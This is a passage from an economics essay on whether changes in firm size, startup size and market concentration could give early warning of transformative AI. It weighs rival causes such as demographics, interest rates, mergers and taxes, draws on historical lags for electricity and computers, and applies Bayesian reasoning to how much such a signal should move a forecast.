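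A boom in tiny firms would change average firm size much more than the share of employment at firms with fewer than 500 people. If 500,000 new firms with three employees each had joined the 2022 economy, average firm size would have fallen by 7%, from 24.7 to 22.9 employees, while the share would have risen only from 45.9% to 46.5%.

### Headcount and output

A firm's headcount leaves out AI agents, contractors and the staff of outside suppliers, and the Business Dynamics Statistics also exclude employees in foreign countries. A cleaner who moves from a bank to a cleaning company is still included in the cleaning company's headcount, but no firm's headcount includes AI agents.

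A firm with high output can therefore look small. For example, a software company with 200 employees might have $50 million in sales, while a competitor sells just as much with 20 employees, some contractors and many AI agents. If an industry had five companies of each kind, the four largest employers would have 73% of employment but only 40% of sales. Judged by employment alone, the industry would look concentrated, and half its firms would look small.

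An alternative measure is sales per employee, which should rise when AI does more of the work but also rises with inflation and market power. If a company raises its prices by 10%, loses 5% of its customers and cuts its staff by 5%, its sales per employee rise by 10% even though it produces 5% less.

Outsourcing distorts the ratio even more. Suppose a company has $10 million in sales, 50 employees and $3 million in purchases from other firms. If it moves 20 of the jobs to a supplier for $2 million a year, sales per employee rise 67%, from $200,000 to $333,000, though nobody has become more productive. Value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms, is distorted less. Per employee, it rises 19%, from $140,000 to $167,000. Value added also excludes what a firm pays for rented AI.

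Forecasters could estimate something similar for whole industries from the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which collects revenue, expenses, payroll and employment. They would still need to adjust the estimate for prices, and it would be available only about 20 months after the year ended, since the Census Bureau released the full 2024 results on September 3, 2026.

### National and local concentration

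The latest national figures show little overall change in concentration. *Still Insignificant* (2025), a report by the technology policy think tank ITIF, compares 889 industries in the 2017 and 2022 Economic Censuses. About 52% became more concentrated and 48% less. A split this uneven could easily arise by chance if each industry were equally likely to go either way. Only 42 industries had a C4 of 80% or more. These counts weight all industries equally, whatever their size, so concentration could still have risen in the industries that matter most to the economy.

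National figures can also move in the opposite direction from local ones. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent bookshop. Every local market is a monopoly, with an HHI of 10,000, while the national HHI is 1,000. A chain then opens a shop in every town and takes half the sales in each. The local HHI falls to 5,000 because two shops now share each market, but the national HHI rises to 2,750.

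*Diverging Trends in National and Local Concentration* (Rossi-Hansberg, Sarte and Trachter, 2021) found that US concentration rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. When a leading firm opened a new site, local concentration fell and stayed lower for at least seven years.

Dominic Smith and Sergio Ocampo got a different result for retail in *The Evolution of U.S. Retail Concentration*. They used Census records of what each store sold, so they could count a supermarket and a toy shop as competitors in toys. On this measure, local concentration rose almost in parallel with national concentration.

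*Local and National Concentration Trends in Jobs and Sales* (2023), by David Autor, Christina Patterson and John Van Reenen, explains part of the disagreement. Average local concentration of employment fell by 7% between 1992 and 2017, mainly because jobs moved from manufacturing, where a few employers often dominate a county, to services, where a county usually has many employers. If each sector had kept its 1992 share of jobs, local concentration would have risen by 9%.

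The evidence for a local rise within industries looks stronger than the evidence from Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, because it comes from Census records. They used the National Establishment Time Series, a commercial database. Leland Crane and Ryan Decker, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, found in 2019 that many of the database's employment figures are estimates and that it tracks changes at individual businesses poorly.

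The national figures are the right ones for testing the forecast that AI will help headquarters take over local businesses. A chain that replaces independent cafés raises national concentration whether or not customers in any one town have fewer choices.

### Faster private data

Private companies publish data sooner than the government, but their figures can differ from the official ones for the same months. ADP Research's *The power of mom-and-pops* (2026), based on the records of a large payroll company, finds that employers with fewer than 20 people added more jobs in the first quarter of 2026 than all larger employers. It gives their gain as 169,000 in one passage and about 200,000 in another. In the official data for that quarter, firms with fewer than 50 employees lost 67,000 jobs and the largest firms gained jobs.

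One reason may be the unit of measurement. FRED's *Nonfarm Private Employment in Medium Establishments with 250 to 499 Employees*, a page from the St. Louis Fed's database, labels ADP's size classes as establishments. If so, a large coffee chain that opens a shop with 15 staff would add 15 jobs to the smallest class in ADP's data, but to the largest class in the official data on firms. ADP's data could therefore show growth at large companies as growth in small businesses.

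Private data also depend on official data. Once a year, ADP adjusts its series to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages through March of the previous year. Gusto's *Small Businesses Add 32,900 Jobs* (2026) describes a sample of about 100,000 firms with 1 to 49 employees. Gusto weights the sample by industry, size and region, and then by company age using the Business Dynamics Statistics.

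Weighting by age makes the sample more representative in normal times, but it could hide a sudden wave of new firms. If the share of small firms that are under two years old had risen from 15% to 20% since the last official figures, the weights would bring it back down to 15%. Gusto's sample also leaves out companies that have grown past 49 employees, so it would lose any startup that was growing into a very large company.

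Studies based on LinkedIn undercount recent hires, because people often add a job to their profile months after starting it. Suppose every startup has ten employees at the end of its first year, but only six have updated their profiles by then and the other four do so over the next two years. A researcher who compares startups founded in 2023 with startups founded in 2025 would see first-year employment fall from ten to six, although nothing has changed. Because AI is also predicted to make new firms smaller, this error could be mistaken for its effect.

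Researchers can avoid the error caused by late profile updates by using saved copies of old data to compare groups as each appeared in the database at the same age. Comparing industries with high and low AI exposure also helps if workers in both are equally slow to update their profiles. Layoffs create an error in the other direction, since people who lose a job may still list it as current.

Technology firms are heavily over-represented in startup databases such as Crunchbase. For example, they might be 10% of all startups but 40% of a database. If all startups began at the same size and AI made only the technology firms 20% smaller, the average startup would shrink by 2% in the economy but by 8% in the database. Startups also often join such databases only when they raise money, so coverage of the newest startups is incomplete and may consist mostly of the best-funded ones.

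Listed companies report their sales every quarter, but in the United States they usually give their number of employees only once a year. Those counts normally include staff abroad, which the Census figures leave out.

### Concentration of market value

Stock prices are available every day, and the share of total market value held by the largest companies is easy to calculate. It measures something different from their share of sales, because investors pay for future profits as well as present ones. A standard formula makes the difference clear:

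value = next year's profit / (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require and g is the rate at which they expect profits to grow forever. Two companies that each expect $1 billion in profit next year, with r at 8% and g at 3%, are worth $20 billion each. If investors come to believe that AI will raise one company's growth to 5%, its value rises to $33 billion and its share of the pair's total value rises from 50% to 62.5%, before it has sold more or hired anyone.

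Market value is attractive as an early warning because investors could react years before AI shows up in sales or employment. But they can be wrong, and a bubble would also raise market values.

Concentration of market value can also change without any news about AI. If r falls from 8% to 7% in the example, the two companies are worth $25 billion and $50 billion, and the faster-growing company's share rises from 62.5% to 67%. Lower interest rates alone can make the market more concentrated because they raise the value of distant profits most.

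Comparing companies' shares of market value with their shares of current sales and profits can show how much of a rise in a company's share of market value depends on expectations. In the example, each company still has half of next year's profit, so their relative value changes only because of what investors expect in later years.

A stock index also omits private companies, however large. When one of them lists its shares, measured concentration can jump without any change in what the company produces.

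## Other causes of the same changes

Even complete and timely figures on firm size would not show why firm size had changed. Firms also grow, shrink and merge because of demographics, interest rates, merger policy, trade and taxes, and some of these affect the same industries as AI at about the same time.

### Slower workforce growth and older firms

The average US firm grew from about 20 employees in 1978 to 24 in 2014, and the share of employment at firms with 250 or more employees rose from 51.6% to 57.3%. In *From Population Growth to Firm Demographics* (2022), Hopenhayn, Neira and Singhania attribute both changes to the aging of firms. Older firms tend to be larger, and the share of firms more than ten years old rose from 32% in 1986 to 48% in 2014. Suppose young firms have ten employees each and older ones have 40. If older firms go from a third of all firms to half, average size rises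 from 20 to 25, although neither kind of firm has grown.

Average size fell among firms of the same age. The aging of firms alone would have raised the overall average by 43%, but the average rose only 17%.

Firms aged because fewer new ones opened. Hopenhayn and colleagues connect this to population through an accounting identity:

entry rate = labor force growth − growth in average firm size + exit rate

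When the labor force grows more slowly, existing firms can absorb a larger share of new workers, which leaves fewer for startups. Labor force growth has fallen by about two percentage points since the 1970s, but the startup rate has fallen by six. Part of the difference arises because older firms close less often, which leaves less room for new ones. The baby boom also contributed, because its entry into the workforce had produced a glut of new firms that then aged at the same time. *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin, 2024) compares US states where labor supply grew at different speeds, and estimates that slower growth in labor supply explains roughly half of the decline in the startup rate.

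Demographic change is the easiest rival cause to allow for, because most people who will be working in the next two decades are already alive and forecasters can compare firms of the same age. Young firms showed little or no trend in size between 1978 and 2014, so a large fall in the size of new firms would stand out. But adjusting for firm age can also remove part of AI's effect, because if AI leads more people to start businesses, the average firm becomes younger and therefore smaller.

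### Interest rates

Low interest rates may help the leading firm in an industry more than its rivals. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) models two firms that invest in better technology, where the one behind must catch up step by step. A lead that earns $1 million a year forever is worth $20 million at an interest rate of 5% and $100 million at 1%, so when rates fall, the leader invests heavily to protect its position. The follower also has more to gain, but it expects costly competition if it draws level, so its investment rises by less.

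The result depends on followers catching up with the leader gradually. If a follower could overtake the leader with a single invention, low rates would encourage it to try. AI might give some followers that chance.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The model reproduces a rise in US profits from 14% to 17% of revenue as the real interest rate fell from 4.7% to 1.1%, but Liu and colleagues chose its parameters to match those profit figures. *A Comment on: "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"* (Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido, 2023) identifies errors in the calculation of how the economy changes over time. With the errors corrected, the gap between leaders and followers grows much more slowly, but the theory still holds.

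*Falling Rates and Rising Superstars* (Kroen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence from surprise changes in interest rates at Federal Reserve announcements between 1994 and 2024. It defines leaders as the top 5% of listed firms in each industry by market value. When rates were near zero, a surprise cut of 0.1 percentage points lowered leaders' borrowing costs by 0.27 points more than other firms'. When rates were 2%, the difference was only 0.06 points. After cuts at low rates, leaders also invested more, bought more assets and increased their revenue faster.

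Kroen and colleagues estimate that rate changes favor neither group when rates are between about 3% and 5%. The Federal Reserve's rate was 3.75% to 4% in October 2026 (Gioino, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*, 2026), so small changes from there should have little effect on concentration. If rates returned to near zero, a rise in concentration would be weaker evidence about AI. High rates could still make new firms smaller, because startups that depend on outside money can afford fewer employees.

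### Mergers and roll-ups

Mergers account for 44% of the rise in US concentration between 1982 and 2012, according to Barkai, Karger and Loring's *M&A and the Rise of Concentration* (2024). They took each workplace's sales in one Economic Census, assigned them to whoever owned the workplace five years later, and recalculated C4, the four largest firms' share of sales. Because each workplace's sales stay the same, any change in C4 comes from ownership. For example, if an industry's four largest firms have 40% of sales and buy a rival with 3%, mergers add three points. If C4 is 46% five years later, the other three points come from growth, new firms and closures.

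Over the whole period, average C4 rose by 9.1 points, of which mergers contributed 4.0, or 44%. Within sectors, mergers accounted for about a third of the increase overall, but 79% in manufacturing and only 18% in wholesale. Their share is higher for the whole economy because activity moved toward services, where concentration is low. This shift reduced the total increase but not the contribution of mergers.

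Four points in 30 years is about 0.7 points every five years. That is nearly as much as the 0.8 points that AI would add in the earlier example where all four leading firms adopt it and none of their rivals do. A forecaster who ignored mergers could easily mistake their effect for that of AI.

Subtracting mergers creates the opposite problem, because it could remove concentration that AI caused. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right that AI makes it worthwhile for headquarters to own local businesses, the quickest way to do so is to buy existing ones, and AI would then raise concentration through a wave of mergers. To identify such mergers, it would help to know whether buyers were choosing businesses whose local knowledge AI can turn into data.

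Private equity funds, which pool investors' money to buy companies, have been consolidating local businesses without needing AI. In a "roll-up", a fund buys one company and then adds its competitors to it. If a town has five medical practices of equal size, its HHI is 2,000. If one practice buys two of the others, the HHI rises to 4,400.

*Painful Bargaining* (Asil, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) studied 21 roll-ups of US anesthesia practices. HHI rose by more than 1,000 points in many large metropolitan areas. Prices rose by about 25% to 35% after a fund bought competing practices, but not after it bought its first one. This suggests that the loss of competition, rather than private equity ownership itself, raised prices.

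Private equity acquisitions grew tenfold in two decades, according to Asil, Ramos and colleagues' *Are Private Equity Funds Liable for Anticompetitive Acquisitions?* (2026). Merger filings are an incomplete record of them because many are too small for the buyer to have to notify the authorities. The anesthesia practices often kept their own names and websites, so a database built from websites could miss the change of owner too. Other companies also buy firms in series. *Serial acquisitions* finds that publicly traded companies outside private equity make more than half of the follow-on purchases.

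Looser merger enforcement should lead to larger firms and higher concentration. Barkai and colleagues planned to estimate this effect by checking past mergers against the government's 1968 and 1982 guidelines, but the Census Bureau had not cleared the results for release when their draft appeared. Over the long run, concentration rose under both strict and lax enforcement, so enforcement has played only a limited role. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?*, from a think tank critical of stricter merger policy, finds that the shares of industries with low, medium and high concentration have been fairly stable for 20 years. Strict enforcement could also hide an effect of AI by blocking the mergers that AI makes attractive.

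### Trade and taxes

Imports can raise measured concentration because the Economic Census covers only businesses in the United States. Suppose domestic producers sell $100 million of furniture, and the four largest account for $40 million of that. If imports then take $20 million of sales from the smaller producers, C4, the four largest producers' share of sales by domestic firms, rises from 40% to 50%, although those four still supply 40% of what customers buy. Average firm size rises if small producers close and falls if large factories lay off workers, so the effect of trade has no single expected direction or size.

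Imports of goods matter most in manufacturing, so they are a poor explanation for changes in law or accounting firms, where AI can do more of the work. Moving office work abroad is harder to rule out, because a company that replaces 50 American programmers with 50 in India loses as many US employees as one that replaces them with AI.

Taxes are harder to rule out as a cause because a rule change affected software companies just before ChatGPT appeared. US companies used to deduct software development costs from their taxable income immediately. From 2022, a 2017 law made them spread these costs over five years, or 15 years for work done abroad. A July 2025 law restored the immediate deduction for domestic work.

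Suppose a startup had $1 million in revenue and spent all of it on American programmers. It made no profit, so under the old rule it owed no tax. Under the five-year rule it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, because the law counted that year as half a year. At a tax rate of 21%, it owed $189,000 on the remaining $900,000.

This gave young software companies with revenue a reason to hire fewer people, although those with little or no revenue were mostly unaffected. The total effect on employment is uncertain. Taxes probably can't explain all of the fall in startup size, since Gupta and colleagues found a similar fall outside technology industries. If taxes were the main cause, hiring of programmers at these startups should also have recovered after the law changed in 2025.

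The causes differ in how fast they work as well as in direction.

| Cause | Average firm size | Concentration | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower workforce growth | Larger | More employment at large firms | Decades |
| Falling rates, when already low | Larger for industry leaders | Higher | Years, but at once for market value |
| Mergers | Larger | Higher if the largest firms are buying | At once |
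| Stricter merger enforcement | Smaller | Lower | Years |
| Imports | Depends on which firms lose sales | Higher among domestic producers if small ones lose | Years |
| Spreading software costs over five years | Smaller for young software firms | Unclear | One or two years |

### The pandemic and the layoffs that followed

New business applications jumped in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. In Gallacher's data on narrowly defined industries, the jump was larger in industries more exposed to AI, probably because people in them could work from home. A forecaster who relied on exposure alone would have seen an apparent effect of AI in 2020. The pattern faded before ChatGPT's release, and Gallacher regards the later growth as a separate event.

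The pandemic also distorts comparisons that start in 2022. Suppose a software company had 1,000 employees in 2019, grew to 2,000 by 2022, and then cut back to 1,500 by 2025. It shrank by 25% in the ChatGPT era but grew by 50% from 2019 to 2025, or about 7% a year, which would be unremarkable for a successful company. Many technology companies followed a similar path, so their layoffs after 2022 are weak evidence about AI unless staff numbers fall well below the pre-pandemic trend.

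Layoffs at the payments company Block show how hard it is to identify the cause in a single case. In February 2026, Block announced that it would lay off around half of its workforce. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, credited AI tools that allow "a new way of working". Critics called this "AI washing" and argued that Block was correcting its pandemic overhiring. *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, denied this.

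Both explanations could be partly true, since an overstaffed company might also find that AI lets it manage with even fewer people. Dorsey's statement can't settle the question because managers have reasons to credit AI when investors are listening. Block's results over the next few years would be better evidence. If Block was mainly correcting overhiring, its staff relative to its volume of business should return to roughly its pre-pandemic level. If AI is doing much of the work, Block should be able to stay well below that level without hiring more contractors or letting its service get worse.

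The same caution applies to counts of layoffs that companies attribute to AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites an estimate from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that AI featured in about 8% of job-cut announcements in early 2026. That figure measures the reasons employers give, so it could rise because AI has become a more acceptable reason to give.

Recent business applications are harder to attribute to the pandemic. In January 2026, applications that the Census Bureau considers likely to lead to hiring were 15.1% higher than a year earlier, while those that stated a plan to hire were 4.4% lower. The bureau's projections may now overstate how many founders will hire, which would explain the difference.

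### Companies that supply AI and companies that use it

Concentration among the suppliers of AI models, chips and cloud computing is different from concentration in the industries that use them. Suppliers can grow very quickly during an investment boom, because customers pay for chips and data centers before anyone knows how useful they will be. Meanwhile, the market shares of law firms, shops and hospitals might not change.

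A boom among suppliers can still raise concentration in national figures. Suppose suppliers account for 2% of the economy's sales and have an average C4 of 60%, while all other industries average 30%. The sales-weighted national average is then 30.6%. If a boom doubles the suppliers' share of sales to 4% and raises their C4 to 90%, the national average rises to 32.4%. That increase of 1.8 points equals the average five-year rise that Autor and colleagues found in finance, even though concentration has not changed in the industries that make up the other 96% of sales.

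Forecasters should therefore track AI suppliers and AI users separately. Rising concentration among suppliers shows that companies are spending heavily on AI, which could be an early sign of transformation or of a bubble. Changes among users are closer to what most of the theories predict. The split has to be by line of business rather than by company, because a company such as Amazon both sells cloud computing and uses AI in its shops and warehouses.

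### Separating AI from the other causes

Most of the startup studies compare industries by AI exposure. This controls for causes that affect all industries alike, such as slower workforce growth, but not for causes that affect exposed industries more, of which remote work is the clearest example.

Across Gallacher's 19 sectors, AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.91, so only about 17% of the variation in AI exposure is independent of remote work (1 − 0.91²). When Gallacher included both measures, the estimated effect of AI on applications fell only from 15 to 11 percentage points, but its standard error rose from 4.4 to 11.2, which makes the result easily consistent with no effect.

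Gallacher argues that the ability to work remotely is almost a by-product of exposure to AI, so adjusting for it removes part of what the study is trying to measure. That is a good reason not to treat the adjusted estimate as the true effect of AI, but it doesn't show that the unadjusted one is correct. Data on industries that are exposed to AI but can't operate remotely would help more, for example those where staff work on computers but have to be on site. Gallacher's comparison of US states found no clear effect of exposure, possibly because each state contains a mix of industries.

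Industries exposed to AI can also be more sensitive to interest rates, since many software startups expect most of their profits far in the future. Under the earlier formula for a company's value, if investors' required return rises from 8% to 9%, a company growing 3% a year loses 17% of its value, and one growing 5% a year loses 25%. If the faster-growing company is also more exposed to AI, comparing companies by exposure would wrongly attribute the difference to AI.

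Timing can help separate the effects of interest rates from those of AI. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so a fall in hiring that began that spring would suggest that interest rates were the cause. The link Gallacher found between exposure and applications became consistently significant in May 2024, four months before the Federal Reserve's first cut. That is evidence against falling rates as the cause, though investors may have expected the cut and acted early.

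Matching changes to AI model releases is less reliable now than it was for ChatGPT. If a major model appears every three months and a forecaster allows six months for it to have an effect, almost any change will seem to follow a release. To avoid this, the forecaster would have to name the release, the industries and the expected delay in advance.

Checks on earlier trends can't rule out a different shock at the same time, such as the first tax bills under the new software rule, which many companies paid in 2023. With only 19 sectors, these checks could also miss a real difference in earlier trends.

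Comparing countries can rule out causes that are specific to one of them. The US tax rule didn't apply to companies in Germany or Japan, so if new firms in the same industries became smaller in all three countries, American tax law would be an unlikely explanation. But the pandemic and remote work affected most rich countries, and many of their central banks raised interest rates at about the same time. Countries also differ in how quickly they adopt AI and how they count firms, so a different result abroad would not prove that AI had no effect in the United States.

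## How early the signal would come, and how much it would tell a forecaster

Even a change in firm size that AI had clearly caused would give no warning if it appeared after AI had transformed the economy. Before anyone can see such a change, AI has to become good enough to do useful work, firms have to adopt it and reorganize around it, some firms have to grow while others shrink or close, and someone has to publish the figures. This can take a long time, as the history of electricity shows.

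### Electric factories

Thomas Edison's company opened a large power station in New York in 1882, but electricity did not supply half of the power in American factories until about 1919. By 1929 it supplied nearly 80%. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that it seldom paid to replace a working factory designed for water or steam power. Many owners just added electric motors to turn the existing shafts, each of which drove a group of machines. The large gains came when they built single-story factories in which every machine had its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work.

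For about three decades before 1919, manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Electricity was one such cause, but owners also had reason to reorganize because mass immigration from Europe had ended and real hourly wages in industry were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier.

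Paul David, one of the two historians, had argued in 1990 that computers were following the same slow path. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson later described a related pattern, the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm with 100 employees has $20 million in sales, or $200,000 per employee. Ten employees spend a year redesigning how the firm works, and sales fall to $18 million. The next year the ten return to their normal jobs and sales reach $24 million. Sales per employee fall by 10% and then rise by 33%, because the firm bears the cost of the redesign in the first year and benefits from it only in the second.

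McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found a J-curve in Census data on US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021, in which firms that adopted AI lost productivity at first and gained in the medium term. These firms also cut staff while adjusting, and early adopters that survived this period tended to grow faster afterward. A manufacturer could therefore shrink in its first years with AI and grow later, so a forecaster who checked only once could conclude either that AI shrinks firms or that it helps them grow.

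### Firms changed before productivity did

The best historical support for an early warning comes from new companies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates the start of the electric era to 1894, when electricity reached about 1% of the power used in the typical industry, and the start of the computer era to 1971, when computers reached about 1% of the capital. Companies newly listed on US stock exchanges made up an unusually large share of the market's value from 1895 to 1929 and again after 1977. Productivity growth didn't pick up until around 1918 and 1997. A forecaster who had recognized the surge in new listings could have had roughly 20 years' warning both times.

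Electricity and computers are only two cases, and the historians chose the dates in hindsight. Industries with more new listings did not reliably use either technology more. Neither technology was transformative in the sense used here, so a forecaster who took the surge in listings as a sign of transformation would have been wrong, though it would have been a good warning of faster productivity growth.

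Other changes took much longer to show. Shares in small companies did not gain on those in large companies any faster in the two eras than at other times. In the industries that later relied most on computers, shares in older companies did better than shares in younger ones between 1971 and 1975. Shares in younger companies clearly did better only over periods ending in 1990 or later, about 20 years after the microprocessor appeared.

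### How long the chain is for AI

AI has spread through business faster than electricity did. In the fall of 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, about 41% of US firms with at least 250 employees were using AI. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that computers, by contrast, spread more slowly than electricity had, even though computer prices fell far faster.

Using AI at all is also different from using it for much of the work. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries poor countries adopted new technologies with less and less delay but fell further behind rich countries in how intensively they used them. The same gap could open between firms. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025,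 which was more than the 4% most forecasters had expected but still a small share.

The table gives a rough range for each step, counted from the release of a major new AI system.

| Step | New firms | Established firms |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 1 to 18 months | 1 to 4 years |
| Reorganization | None | 2 to 5 years |
| Growth, decline and closure | Up to 1 year | 5 to 20 years |
| Publication | 2 weeks to 7 months | 2 to 7 years |
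| Total | 2 months to 3 years | 10 to 36 years |

Adoption times for new firms range from the shortest, based on Bena and colleagues, who could detect extra startups in industries exposed to AI from the first quarter of 2023, to the longest, based on Gallacher's data on business applications, where the link with AI exposure became consistent only in May 2024. Measuring a firm's size one year after founding adds a year.

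For established firms, the range for reorganization comes from the studies of information technology, which found effects after two to five years. Market shares usually need at least five years to change by more than their normal swings, and judging by the computer era, a new generation of leading companies can take 20 years to emerge. Publication takes up to seven years because a change that just misses one Economic Census isn't recorded until the next. Some firms reorganize while others are still adopting, so the total time is probably shorter than the sum of these steps. A wave of mergers would shorten it further.

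Average firm size would respond slowly even to a large change among new firms. Suppose firms under three years old are 20% of all firms and have five employees each, while the rest have 30 each, so the average is 25. If AI makes the young firms 25% smaller, the average falls by 1%, to 24.75.

The total for new firms also leaves out the time it takes someone to notice the signal. Bena and colleagues' paper is dated July 2026, more than three years after the first quarter in which the effect it reports appears. To get the warning in time, a forecaster would have to decide in advance what to look for and repeat the analysis whenever new data come out.

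### Fast and slow arrivals

Forecasts of when very capable AI will arrive have varied by decades. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the median Metaculus forecast for a general AI system moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 by late 2024. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a faster path in which AI far surpasses people by the end of 2027. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, AI would reach the same point between spring 2028 and early 2029.

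The next table uses 2029 as a fast arrival of transformative AI and 2062 as a slow one. Both dates are only examples, since the economy could take years to change after the technology exists. The chain starts with ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022.

| Where the change occurs | When it becomes visible | Warning before 2029 | Warning before 2062 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New firms | 2023 to 2026 | 3 to 6 years | 36 to 39 years |
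| Market shares of established firms | 2033 to 2059 | None | 3 to 29 years |

Concentration among established firms is useless as a warning of a fast arrival. New firms would give enough notice of either a fast or a slow arrival, but they would look much the same in 2026 whether AI was going to transform the economy in three years or in 36. The speed at which the change grows would be better evidence of the date. If each year's new firms fell further below the old trend than the previous year's, a nearby date would be more plausible than if the gap stayed at 10%.

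The slow date may deserve less weight than it once did. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. He also notes that AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected. AI's abilities have evidently advanced much faster than the later steps in the chain.

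### The Stanford tracker

The most systematic attempt to detect a transformation in economic data is the Transformation Tracker, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes. It builds on a 2021 paper in which the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus asked whether AI and information technology were about to set off rapidly accelerating growth. Nordhaus proposed six signs:

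- Capital can easily replace labor.
- Productivity growth speeds up.
- Capital receives a growing share of income.
- Capital grows faster than output.
- Information technology makes up a growing share of capital.
- More productivity growth goes unrecorded in official accounts.

He concluded that such a change was not near. The Stanford researchers kept the signs based on productivity growth, capital's share of income and information technology, and added others, such as interest rates and energy use. None of their 12 indicators measures firm size, concentration or span of control. On July 1, 2026, they saw no decisive evidence of transformation.

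| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; information technology's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain, measured for electronics and for the highest industry |
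| Contradictory evidence | None |

The ratings come from comparing recent data with simulated paths. For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measure how far the data deviate from it and how long they take to return. They then simulate many possible paths after 2019 with the same kind of random swings, centered on the trend's level in 2010. The latest one-year average counts as strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th percentile of these paths, mild evidence if it is from the 80th up to the 95th, and contradictory evidence if it is at or below the 20th.

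Centering the paths on 2010 strongly affects the results. Suppose an industry's C4 was 30% in 2010, has risen by one point every five years for decades, and normally strays from its trend by about a point. By 2025 it is 33%. The 95th percentile of the simulated paths is about 31.6%, so the tracker would rate the rise as strong evidence, even though C4 has only followed its old trend. The researchers chose this design partly to count a trend's persistence as evidence. Both of the indicators they rate as strong are long upward trends that have continued.

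Six of the 12 indicators are at or above the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent and centered on their 2010 levels, at least six would get there by chance only about 2% of the time. But they overlap heavily (three describe investment in software and computers, for instance), so the count is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers also interpret it cautiously.

### Whether firm size would qualify

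The Stanford researchers left out one of Nordhaus's signs, the ratio of capital to output, because they couldn't say whether it should rise or fall. Companies might first build up a lot of machines and data centers, which would raise the ratio. Once AI can run much of the economy, each unit of capital should produce more, which would lower the ratio. David and Wright found a similar pattern with electricity. The ratio rose in every major group of industries between 1899 and 1909 and in 12 of 17 during the next decade, then fell in all but two during the 1920s.

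Average firm size would fail as an early warning indicator for the same reason. In the model by Imas and colleagues, it falls, jumps and then falls again as AI improves. The average span of control would fail too, because AI could lower it by replacing a manager's team or raise it by making a larger team possible.

Concentration has a clearer expected direction, since most models that predict a change predict a rise in large markets. But concentration has long been trending upward, and the tracker's method could mistake that trend for evidence of AI. The size of new firms is a better indicator because the startup studies all point to smaller firms in exposed industries, and official data on firms by age go back far enough to simulate normal changes. But the prediction of smaller firms holds only for the early stage of AI. A forecaster would have to drop it if startups made up of AI agents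 later grew into firms with thousands of employees.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab deliberately tracks direct economic effects instead of more speculative leading indicators, so the 12 series in its tracker would be expected to move during a transformation, not necessarily before it. The absence of firm measures from the tracker is therefore little evidence about their value as a warning.

### How much a signal should change a forecast

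Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that transformative AI is near. New firms then become much smaller in exposed industries. The forecaster judges that this had a 50% chance of happening if transformative AI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.10 / 0.34 = 29%

If both chances were 30%, the probability would stay at 20%. Average firm size is roughly such a case, because AI could raise or lower it.

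The table shows how the result depends on the rate of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is the first column divided by the second.

| Chance of signal if AI is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability if the signal appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 1.7 | 29% | 15% |
| 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 38% | 14% |
| 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% | 12% |

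The Stanford cut-offs don't justify the last two rows, because the simulations cover only the kinds of variation present before 2020. Under that variation, random swings should take an indicator past the 80th percentile 20% of the time and past the 95th 5% of the time. The simulations don't allow for a new tax rule or a sudden shift to remote work, both of which could make new firms smaller or more numerous without AI. For firm measures, a false alarm rate of 30% is more realistic than 5%.

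The chance of seeing the signal if transformative AI is near is even harder to estimate. Nobody has observed the years before transformative AI, so the 50% has to come from theory and judgment. It is a conditional forecast, which predicts one thing assuming another is true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts as a remaining challenge. A forecaster could still ask several people and AI systems for both probabilities and see how much the answers vary. If the 50% could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, the updated probability could be anywhere from 20% to 37%.

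Three weak, independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.7, would together raise a forecaster's probability from 20% to about 54%. But if remote work caused all three, the second and third would add almost nothing, and the forecaster should stay close to the 29% justified by the first.

### Interest rates, capital's share and AI revenue

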